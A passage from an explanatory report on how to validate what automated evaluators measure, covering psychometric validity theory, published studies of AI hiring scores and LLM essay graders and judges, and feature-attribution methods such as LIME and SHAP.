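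To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates every correlation between the measures. The numbers below are one corner of a larger, made-up matrix that Campbell and Fiske used to explain the idea, and the traits and methods are also illustrative.

| | Argument, by scorer | Grammar, by scorer | Argument, by teachers | Grammar, by teachers |
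|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, by scorer | (0.89) | | | |
| Grammar, by scorer | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Argument, by teachers | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Grammar, by teachers | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a method agrees with itself. The other cells should meet these requirements:

- The same trait measured by different methods should correlate substantially. Both values are 0.57, which is evidence of convergent validity.
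- Those values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They do, since 0.57 is well above 0.22.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The scorer passes narrowly (0.57 against 0.51), but the teachers fail (0.57 against 0.68).
- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method one uses. Checking this takes at least three traits.

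All but the first check discriminant validity, which is evidence that a test does not measure something else. The matrix also shows roughly how much the method contributes to the correlations. Argument and grammar correlate at 0.51 when the scorer rates both, but at only 0.22 when the scorer rates one and the teachers rate the other.

Real tests often did worse than the invented ones. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and for honesty the figure was 0.12. Campbell and Fiske also rearranged data from R. L. Thorndike on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. They found that three parts of the test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness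 at 0.29 to 0.48. So there was little sign that "social intelligence" was a separate ability.

The essay scorer from the start of this report, which weights length at 0.9 and argument quality at 0.1, does well on convergent validity because its scores correlate with argument quality at 0.75. But it fails a discriminant check. Better arguers write more in this example, so a perfect measure of argument quality would correlate with length at 0.70. The scorer correlates with length at over 0.99, which an outsider could discover from the scores and word counts alone.

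### Too narrow and too broad at once

Samuel Messick, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, sorted the ways a test can fail into two categories (Messick, 1995). Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also vary for reasons outside the construct.

The essay scorer has both problems, and one can calculate the size of the second. Split length into a part that goes with argument quality and a part U that doesn't:

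L = 0.7A + U, where U has a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

f = 0.9L + 0.1A = 0.73A + 0.9U

U contributes 0.9² × 0.51 = 0.413 of the total variance of 0.946. If the construct is argument quality, 44% of the variance in scores is irrelevant to it. The other 56% is associated with argument quality, but mostly through length. The scorer also underrepresents the construct, because it gives argument quality itself so little weight.

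The vendor might instead claim that the formula measures writing ability, which would make some of the variance from length relevant. But writing ability also includes grammar, organisation and vocabulary, and the formula has no terms for these. The broader claim would therefore reduce the irrelevant variance but leave more of the construct unmeasured.

Psychometricians can check for irrelevant variance by looking at the effects of coaching. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises both test scores and performance at school, the test responds to a real improvement, but if it raises only test scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Teaching students to pad their essays would clearly raise only their test scores.

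### Five sources of evidence

The field's main rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American organisations publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and AERA, an association of education researchers. In the definition quoted by Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, validity is the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the uses someone proposes. The 2014 edition lists five sources of evidence:

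- **Test content**: whether the tasks cover the construct, for example whether the essay questions call for an argument at all.
- **Response processes**: whether the people taking the test, and whoever scores it, do what the interpretation assumes.
- **Internal structure**: whether the parts of the test relate to each other as the theory of the construct predicts.
- **Relations to other variables**: convergent and discriminant correlations, and predictions of later outcomes.
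- **Consequences of testing**: whether using the test has the intended effects, and whether any harm comes from a flaw in what it measures.

Evidence on response processes comes closest to showing what drives a judgment. A researcher can ask test takers to think aloud, or can read their drafts, time their answers or track their eyes. If the errors on a mathematics test show that many low scorers misread the questions, a low score means something different from what the test's name suggests. Cronbach and Meehl describe a study of this kind, which found that a US Navy aptitude test about relative movement involved two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

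The *Standards* apply the same idea to judges. If graders should apply certain criteria, someone should check that they do and that irrelevant things, such as handwriting, don't sway them. One such check is a counterfactual test in which graders score the same essay in neat and in messy handwriting. With a learned evaluator, the model is the judge, so evidence about what changes its output is the same kind of evidence.

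Psychometricians can sometimes learn what a test measures by studying its scoring rule. Many early studies measured "empathy" by how well a judge could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a mathematical analysis showed that these scores depended on several of the judge's attributes that affect how he or she sees anybody. A high score was therefore not evidence of skill at reading a particular person.

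Psychologists have disagreed about whether analysing what determines behaviour in a test is part of validating it. Anne Anastasi, a leading writer on testing, warned against confusing such analysis with the test's validity, while Cronbach and Meehl called it "a most important type of validation". Their view seems better for learned evaluators, since the essay scorer's correlation with argument quality seems to support its validity until someone examines how the scorer produces its scores. Process evidence still isn't enough to establish validity, because a grader could apply exactly the right criteria to answers to a badly chosen question.

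The 2014 edition is still current as of early December 2026, though a revision is under way. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) said the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. A session for AERA and NCME members presented major changes to the chapters on applications, including workplace testing. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for coverage of machine learning and automation.

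### Kane and Borsboom on what makes an answer true

The definition in the *Standards* makes validity a property of an interpretation and a use. The American psychometrician Michael Kane has developed this view since the early 1990s into what he calls an argument-based approach. Whoever proposes a use of the scores first writes down every inference that leads from a person's performance to the decision. They or a critic then test each inference, starting with the doubtful ones.

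Suppose a school wants to use the essay scorer to send students who argue poorly to a remedial class. It has to show that the scoring rule rewards good argument, that a score on one essay generalises to other essays, that skill in timed essays extends to coursework, and that students below the cut-off benefit from the class. It can't show the first of these. The school could still defend a more modest use, in which it treats the score as an estimate of the grade a teacher would give and uses it only to pick out essays for a second teacher to read. It would then need evidence that the estimates are accurate and that students aren't padding their essays. On Kane's approach, then, a good answer to "what are you assessing?" has to include what the score is for.

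Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. They think validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than correlations with other attributes. This makes something like response-process evidence central to validation.

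*Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, says that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. The paper adds that whether the sentence is true depends on what "measures" means. In classical test theory, for instance, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. Every scorer with stable averages measures a true score in that sense, including one that only counts words. So a student who is correctly told that a scorer measures their true score learns nothing about whether it measures argument. Latent variable theory instead treats the attribute as something underlying the scores that can explain them.

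Taken literally, the causal definition implies that the essay scorer assesses argument quality, if argument quality exists, because its weight of 0.1 means it causes some variation in the scores. The same would be true of a scorer with the weights swapped. The definition only establishes whether a score measures something at all, and a student would also want to know how strongly the score responds to argument quality and what else it responds to.

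Now suppose the vendor deletes the argument term and scores length alone. The score's correlation with argument quality is 0.70, but whether it measures argument quality depends on why the two are correlated. If having more to argue makes students write more, argument quality affects length, and length measures it somewhat as the height of a mercury column measures temperature, though much less precisely. Suppose instead that some students have more practice in writing, and that practice makes their essays longer and better argued. If argument quality itself has no effect on length, the score doesn't measure it at all, even though the correlation is still 0.70.

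Borsboom et al.'s *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that the causal claim in latent variable models concerns differences between people and doesn't carry over to the individual. Differences in conscientiousness might explain why some applicants score higher than others, but it doesn't follow that one applicant's score would go up if she became more conscientious. To show that, a researcher needs a model of what happens within a person.

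The two approaches also treat error differently. Kane's entitles a vendor with a careful, well-tested argument to its interpretation until somebody finds a flaw, whereas under Borsboom's that interpretation may have been false all along. Meeting Kane's standard is probably enough to make a disclosure honest, but for a disclosure that names a trait to be true, something like Borsboom's conditions must hold as well.

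### Prediction without a trait

A disclosure doesn't have to name a trait. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The right evidence for the test is then its correlation with that outcome, and the employer doesn't need to say what mental quality the test measures.

Even when a test predicts well, it can be hard to name what it measures. Psychologists built the scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire, by comparing psychiatric patients' answers with other people's. They derived one scale, Pd, from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone later turned out to score high on it too, as did teenagers whose classmates thought them irresponsible. A study found that professional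 actors also scored high, as clinicians would have expected. Supervisors tended to describe high-scoring nurses as "not shy" and "unafraid of mental patients".

Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors", two groups that score high on the same MMPI scale. They don't conclude from the differences between these groups that the scale measures nothing. Clinicians who knew the MMPI could guess these results, which suggests that they had a rough theory of a trait in mind. But that theory came from years of research done after the scale was already a working predictor.

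Many learned evaluators are built the way the Pd scale was, but with far more features and often without the later research that the scale received. Lane's *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, citing Messick, describes validation as starting with a construct and then looking for ways to assess it. A developer who trains a model only to predict an outcome starts with the outcome instead. Training then favours any combination of features that improves the prediction, whether or not that combination matches a named trait.

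Suppose a retailer trains a model to predict which new employees will stay for a year. Staying depends on commute length, wages at nearby shops, childcare, health and the manager, as well as on anything one might call commitment. The model may predict well by combining signs of all of these. If the retailer calls the output a "commitment score", an applicant who moves closer to the shop will appear to become more committed. It is better to tell applicants, "We estimate how likely you are to stay for a year", which the retailer can check against whether employees actually stay.

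The retailer can reasonably want only to predict who will stay, but a prediction without a construct gives little guidance once conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody knows the test's correlation, and so has to rely on what psychologists have learned about the general trait. If the retailer opens a shop next to a railway station, the old correlation doesn't show whether the scores will predict who stays at that shop.

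A model built for prediction can still turn out to measure a trait. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust an IQ of 135 over three teachers who complained about how stupid the child was. They compare this to the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. People came to trust it more than touch because it gave more regular results and a theory of heat explained why. An evaluator trained on human ratings could in principle become more trustworthy than those ratings in the same way, but its developer would need that kind of evidence before calling the score a measure of anything beyond the ratings.

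### Traits that people define together

Some critics think the whole approach is wrong for certain traits, so more evidence would not help. *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2023) argues that AI hiring tools share the assumptions of traditional psychometric tests. Both assume that an attribute is stable across time and settings, and that each person has one true value of it, which can be expressed as a number. Both treat variation around that value as error. That may suit a task such as lifting a given weight. But the paper argues that teamwork and creativity get their meaning from particular people working together in a particular setting, so there is no single true value to find, and employers should want to know about differences between settings.

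Aizenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant, Paul, who wants to describe how his team covered for sick colleagues during the pandemic. In a face-to-face interview, he can explain why the experience mattered to him and correct a misunderstanding. In a recorded AI interview, software turns his words, tone and facial expressions into a teamwork score, and the employer may never hear the story. In their view, Paul loses autonomy over how he represents himself, and this injures his dignity.

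Psychometricians have a reasonable reply to the claim about stability. For Cronbach and Meehl, whether stable scores count for or against a test depends on the theory of the construct. If the theory said that teamwork varies with the team, a test that gave Paul the same score everywhere would be suspect. They also don't assume that everyone means the same thing by a word. If one person counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. The test's author must therefore state the theory clearly enough for others to reject it, and users who reject it must validate the test for themselves.

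That reply doesn't answer the complaint about autonomy. A vendor could define teamwork carefully and measure it well without giving Paul any say in the definition. But conversation is also a flawed assessment, because an interviewer may understand Paul's story perfectly and still be swayed by his voice, which is the halo effect again. The critics' case seems strongest against a vendor that sells one teamwork score to both a hospital and a sales firm. They probably want different things from a team, so the vendor would have to say whose idea of teamwork the score reflects and validate it separately for the other employer.

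## What has validation found when applied to automated evaluators?

Vendors sold automated hiring scores for years before most of them published evidence of what the scores measured. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues searched the websites of 19 vendors in April 2019. The products scored questionnaires, games and recorded videos. Fourteen vendors gave no information about validation, and two said only that they had validated their tests. Of the remaining three, one offered a partial description, one a small case study and one several studies. Yet 16 of the 19 mentioned bias or legal compliance.

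US law may explain the difference. Under 1978 federal guidelines, an employer typically has to defend a test as valid once someone shows that it selects one group at a much lower rate than another. A vendor whose test selects all groups at similar rates may therefore never have to show that the test is valid. Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public material, so some vendors may have had private evidence.

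### HireVue's competency scores

HireVue, which sells software for recorded interviews, was one of the fourteen. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), published later by its staff, lists competencies the company assesses, such as team orientation, composure and problem solving. Interviews usually include one question per competency, and the software transcribes the answer and scores the text.

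According to the white paper, the interview scores correlate at 0.55 to 0.74 with trained evaluators' ratings of the same competency. Leutner and colleagues present this as confirmation that the scores measure what they should, but they give no correlations between different competencies. Without them, readers can't tell whether the composure score measures composure or just how well applicants express themselves.

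The white paper also reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between the score and outcomes in six jobs. For sales representatives in technology services, the score correlated at 0.42 with sales performance. The highest correlation, 0.49, was for flight attendants, but the white paper lists the outcome for them as "hiring outcomes". This seems to mean the score predicted whom the airline hired, which is weaker evidence than predicting who did the job well.

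Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, later supplied correlations between competencies. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue. The company trained thirty people to rate real applicants' answers on 15 competencies, with at least two people rating each answer. It then built a model for each competency that predicts the average rating from the words in the transcript, ignoring the applicant's face and voice. The main results were:

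- The scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency.
- When applicants took an assessment of the same competency twice, the two scores correlated at 0.72.
- Scores for different competencies correlated with each other at 0.58.
- An applicant's average score correlated at 0.24 with job performance, across five organisations.

The correlation of 0.66 is high, given how noisy the human ratings are. The averaged ratings had a reliability that was also 0.66, so even a perfect measure of the trait could correlate with them at no more than about √0.66, or 0.81.

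The 0.58 is more awkward for HireVue because it means scores for different competencies correlate with each other almost as strongly as they do with the human ratings. Thirteen of the 15 competencies still pass one of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, since their scores correlate more with ratings of the same competency than with scores for other competencies. Communication clearly fails, because its score correlates at 0.74 with the other competency scores, significantly more than with evaluators' ratings of communication.

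Liff and colleagues suspect that much of the overlap comes from the method itself. One reason may be that they trained a language model to predict communication ratings before using it to produce features for all the competencies. The composure and teamwork scores therefore both depend partly on features tuned to communication.

The correlation with job performance doesn't show what the individual competency scores measure. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variance in performance, which may well be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants. But it was calculated from the average of each applicant's competency scores, so it would be the same if HireVue shuffled the names of the competencies.

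### Conscientious according to whom?

A model trained on people's ratings learns how those raters see an applicant, and others may see the applicant differently. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, studied this difference using 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers. Many interviewees filled in a questionnaire on five personality traits, and raters who watched the videos judged the same traits. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the questionnaire scores and another to predict the raters' judgments. Both sets used the same kinds of features, including word counts, pitch, loudness and facial movements.

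| Average over three samples | Models trained on self-reports | Models trained on observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a model's score and the report of the same trait | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| That correlation minus the typical one between different traits, across methods | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That correlation minus the typical one between different traits, within a method | −0.05 | 0.09 |

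The first row shows convergent validity, and the other two show discriminant validity. The −0.05 means that different traits measured in the same way were more alike than the same trait measured in two ways. For conscientiousness, the models trained on self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.01 with what people wrote about themselves.

The models trained on observers' ratings look much better. Their average of 0.40 is respectable because observers themselves often disagree. The reliability of a single observer's rating was 0.46 in one sample and 0.27 in another. When Hickman and colleagues applied these models to interviews with different questions, the pattern of correlations persisted and the scores predicted some academic outcomes, though the evidence for their reliability was mixed. This matters because some vendors let employers use a model with questions it was not trained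 on.

However, observers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated at only 0.09 with interviewees' ratings of themselves, compared with 0.33 for extraversion. A score could therefore be a good measure of how conscientious someone seems on video but a very poor measure of how conscientious they consider themselves. Both kinds of rating are imperfect measures of the trait, since people flatter themselves and observers see only a few minutes of behaviour. A vendor with this evidence could truthfully tell applicants that it estimates how conscientious observers would rate them, but it would need more evidence to claim that it measures how conscientious they are.

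*Beyond traditional interviews* reports a similar gap. Its algorithm explained 32% of the variance in observers' ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness, but only 12% in self-reports. It explained more when the interview question was relevant to the trait, which suggests that the answers contain some information about personality. The scores were less stable over seven months than the researchers wanted.

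### Where automated scores do well

An automated score can be a good substitute for expert judgment when an employer can't pay experts to read every applicant's answers. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) brings together six studies based on real selection systems and reports that models can score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, often with better validity and with little or no adverse impact on protected groups. It cites an earlier estimate that computer scoring could save one organisation $210,000 a year.

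One of the six studies used 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organisations. Two experts rated each answer for one competency, providing exceptional service. The researchers found that a model trained on answers to some questions could also score answers to new questions about that competency. This is better evidence that the model measures a trait than success on one question would be, because a model that had only learned which words go with a good answer to that question would probably fail on the next. Many of the authors work for companies that build or use such tools, including Modern Hire and Amazon.

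Hilliard (2024), in *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools*, found that machine learning can also improve a test that people already score with simple rules. The test measures personality by having people choose between images.

In most of this work, "accurate" means close to the experts' ratings. A model that matches those ratings more closely won't show whether the experts were rating exceptional service or partly rating fluency.

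### LLM graders rank essays alike but mark them differently

An LLM can grade an essay from a written rubric without training on graded essays from the same exam. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 2,377 essays to 12 LLM graders. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English.

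On the Portuguese essays, all the graders' marks correlated about equally well with the human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by as much as 219 points. Meta's Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human scores on average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay.

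Trained human raters differ far less in severity than LLMs do. On the English essays, the average marks of two human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the LLMs' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. These differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under those of Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh grader. Adjusting its marks using 100 human-graded essays cut that figure to 10%, but then another 16% passed that had failed under the human scores.

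Model updates can also change the grading standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched versions between two year groups might conclude that its students had become much worse at writing. Validation evidence for the old version would not automatically apply to the new one, even if the vendor's description of what the model assesses stayed the same.

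The best LLM graders came fairly close to people at ranking English essays. Depending on the set of essays, the best one correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with a trained rater, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second trained rater. On one set of long narrative essays, it correlated more strongly with the first rater than the second rater did. Sunkavalli also found that asking an LLM to grade an essay several times makes the score more stable but not more accurate, so a vendor can't establish that its scores are accurate by showing that they are consistent.

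When a model marks several qualities separately, each mark needs its own evidence. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), agreement between a model and human raters on grammar was only 0.203, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model marked grammar about a point lower than people did. The paper suggests that the model focused on formal correctness, while human raters forgave errors as long as the message was clear. The two sets of marks seem to measure different things, even though both could truthfully be described as assessments of grammar.

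The halo effect can also distort marks for different qualities. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLMs might be more prone to it than people. A second comparison, in which both graded the same English essays for the same traits, gave no good evidence of that. Asking for each quality in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

A judge's score can also track a different quality from the one named in its label. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers, and an LLM judge scored the interpretations for "correctness". Across the five models, the judge's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of coherence, but only 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy. Models with higher "correctness"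 scores therefore tended to write more coherent interpretations, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

Five models are too few to establish the pattern firmly, but some cases fit it. In one, a speaker was merely acknowledging a change of topic. The judge gave full marks for correctness to a sentence that named the topic, but the human raters scored it low because it treated the remark as a substantive point.

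### Testing with résumés of known quality

Human ratings are an imperfect standard, so some researchers build test cases whose right answers they know in advance. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues started from 186 job descriptions and used LLMs to write a basic résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They added one to three preferred qualifications to make a better résumé, and removed one to three required qualifications to make a worse one.

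A valid screener should choose the better résumé. It should also decline to choose between two résumés that list the same qualifications and differ only in wording and in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. The table shows how often six of the nine LLMs did each for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
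| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 and Gemma each did well on only one of the two tests, so an auditor who ran just one test would have approved one of these models. Llama 3.3 rarely picked a winner when the candidates were equally good, but it also declined to choose in 26% of cases where one was clearly better. Gemma nearly always found the better candidate, but it also usually picked a winner when they were equally good.

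When two résumés differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. With three differences, it was right about 98% of the time or more. Most models' mistakes were declining to choose, which is less harmful if a person then reads both résumés. On real résumés from Reddit, models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average. The newest models tested date from 2025, and larger, newer models generally did better, so current models may well be more accurate.

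The test assumes that the employer's listed qualifications are relevant to the job. A screener could score perfectly by counting matches between the résumé and the job description, even if half the listed qualifications had no effect on job performance. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

### Do judges notice when the right verdict changes?

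Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied the same two-sided idea to seven LLM judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, register or clause order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim too strong, for example by extending a result from one basin to all basins or by deleting "may". Three people independently judged whether each edit made the claim go too far, and the researchers dropped edits that these people had not read as intended.

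The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A test of stability alone would have rated these judges excellent. A judge could score even higher on such a test by giving every claim the same verdict without reading any of them.

The judges also missed some kinds of edits more often than others. They changed their verdict after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, but after only 21% of edits that removed a hedge. Someone who relied on them to catch overclaiming would therefore miss claims that sound too certain more often than claims that cover too many cases. "It checks whether claims are supported" would describe the judges' instructions better than what changes their verdicts.

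The 31.9% figure depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which the judge stayed stable under at least 90% of harmless edits. A looser cut-off would catch more overclaiming, but the judge would also react to more changes in formatting and word order.

### Good correlations from the wrong features

Most validation of LLM measurements doesn't go this far. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers had used LLMs to measure something. Eight had no validation, and 28 of the other 42 had evidence on only one aspect of validity. The most common check, used in 38 tasks, was for convergent validity, typically the easiest kind of evidence to get from a proxy.

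Chen and colleagues tested how well proxies alone can reproduce the labels that developers use to check judges. On five public sets of labels, simple predictors that used only the surface form of two competing answers got 55% to 67% of the labels right, where guessing would get about half. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. RewardBench's developers had tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring long answers, but choosing the shorter answer then gave the right label for 59.7% of pairs. A judge that agrees with two-thirds of the votes in such a set may therefore have learned little about quality.

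A score's correlation with human ratings can also stay almost the same when the features behind the score change. HireVue's white paper describes a scoring model under which women passed much less often than men. The developers removed or down-weighted features that were strongly related to gender and contributed little to accuracy. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's rose from 0.76 to 0.93, while the correlation with evaluators' ratings fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

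An outsider who can submit edited answers could discover some of these influences without seeing inside the model, but only by thinking of the right edits. One model in the white paper had 13,335 features. One of them, words about cognitive states, accounted for 0.19% of the model's performance but 7% of the gender difference in scores. HireVue deleted it after examining each feature's contribution. An outsider with a few hundred edited transcripts would probably never have tested that feature.

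## Can feature attribution identify what drove a score?

HireVue's check of each feature's contribution covered the model as a whole. Feature attribution divides credit for a single score among the input features, so a vendor could use it to tell one applicant or student what mattered in their case. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all compare the real input with altered or hypothetical ones, and the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison inputs.

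### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple formula to a complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. For an essay, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the essay and delete random words from each.
2. Run the evaluator on every copy and record the score.
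3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Find the linear formula, using at most K words, that best predicts the scores from the words that remain. Errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the evaluator, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words z still contains. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which rules out any formula with more than K words.

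Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The model classified about 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The accuracy figure had concealed this use of a proxy. Anyone could confirm the proxy by counting words in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

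LIME can fail if the model's behaviour changes sharply between very similar inputs, because then no linear formula fits. The choice of features also limits it. For example, a list of the words present in an essay can't express whether its points come in a sensible order. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. This is one way to do the validation that the CFPB asked of creditors in its endnote.

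For the essay scorer f = 0.9L + 0.1A, with length L and argument quality A as the features, LIME would recover the weights 0.9 and 0.1 for every essay, as long as the penalty didn't distort them.

### SHAP: dividing up the score

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among features, and called the result SHAP. The credit for feature i is

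φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The value v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added.

If we reveal the features one at a time, the expected score can change when feature i appears. The formula averages that change over every possible order of the features. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

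Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, only this division has all three of the following properties. The credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score. A missing feature gets no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's credit doesn't fall.

A scorer with thirty features, like Page's, has more than a billion possible sets of features, so for complicated models, software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of the sets. One common method, Kernel SHAP, fits a regression like LIME's with specially chosen weights.

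### One essay, two divisions

An essay with L = 2 and A = 1 is very long and fairly well argued. Its score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The average score is 0, so the two credits must add up to 1.9.

To use the formula, one has to decide what score to expect if one knows the essay's length but not its argument quality. One option is to draw the missing feature independently, as if it came from an essay picked at random. The average of either feature is 0, so the expected scores are

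- with length known: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- with argument known: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The other option is to draw the missing feature only from essays that share the known one. The correlation is 0.7, so if the relationship is linear, essays with L = 2 have an average argument quality of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Essays with A = 1 have an average length of 0.7. The expected scores become

- with length known: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 1.94
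- with argument known: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

With two features there are only two possible orders, so each credit is the average of two changes.

| | Missing feature drawn independently | Missing feature drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Change from length, revealed first | 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.94 − 0 = 1.94 |
| Change from length, revealed second | 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 | 1.9 − 0.73 = 1.17 |
| **Credit for length** | **1.8** | **1.555** |
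| Change from argument, revealed first | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.73 − 0 = 0.73 |
| Change from argument, revealed second | 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1 | 1.9 − 1.94 = −0.04 |
| **Credit for argument** | **0.1** | **0.345** |

(The −0.04 arises because an argument quality of 1 is slightly disappointing for an essay this long.)

A vendor could therefore report that length accounts for 95% or 82% of the score, and call either figure a SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional expectations, then offer feature independence as an assumption that makes them easier to compute.

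*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on the question being asked. The independent version is "true to the model". For a linear formula, it equals the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, so it shows what the formula does with this essay. The conditional version is "true to the data". It shows how much one learns about the score from the feature's value, including anything one can infer from that value about other features. The two versions differ in much the same way as a weight and a structure coefficient.

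If the vendor deletes the argument term, leaving f = 0.9L, the independent version gives argument quality no credit. The conditional version still gives it 0.315, because essays with good arguments tend to be long. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but the conditional version still gave body mass index some of the credit.

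A lender writing a refusal notice under Regulation B should use the independent version, since the notice may list only factors that the system scored. But the conditional version can help someone looking for discrimination, because it may show that other features act as proxies for ethnicity after a lender removes ethnicity from its model. The independent version will always give ethnicity zero credit in that case.

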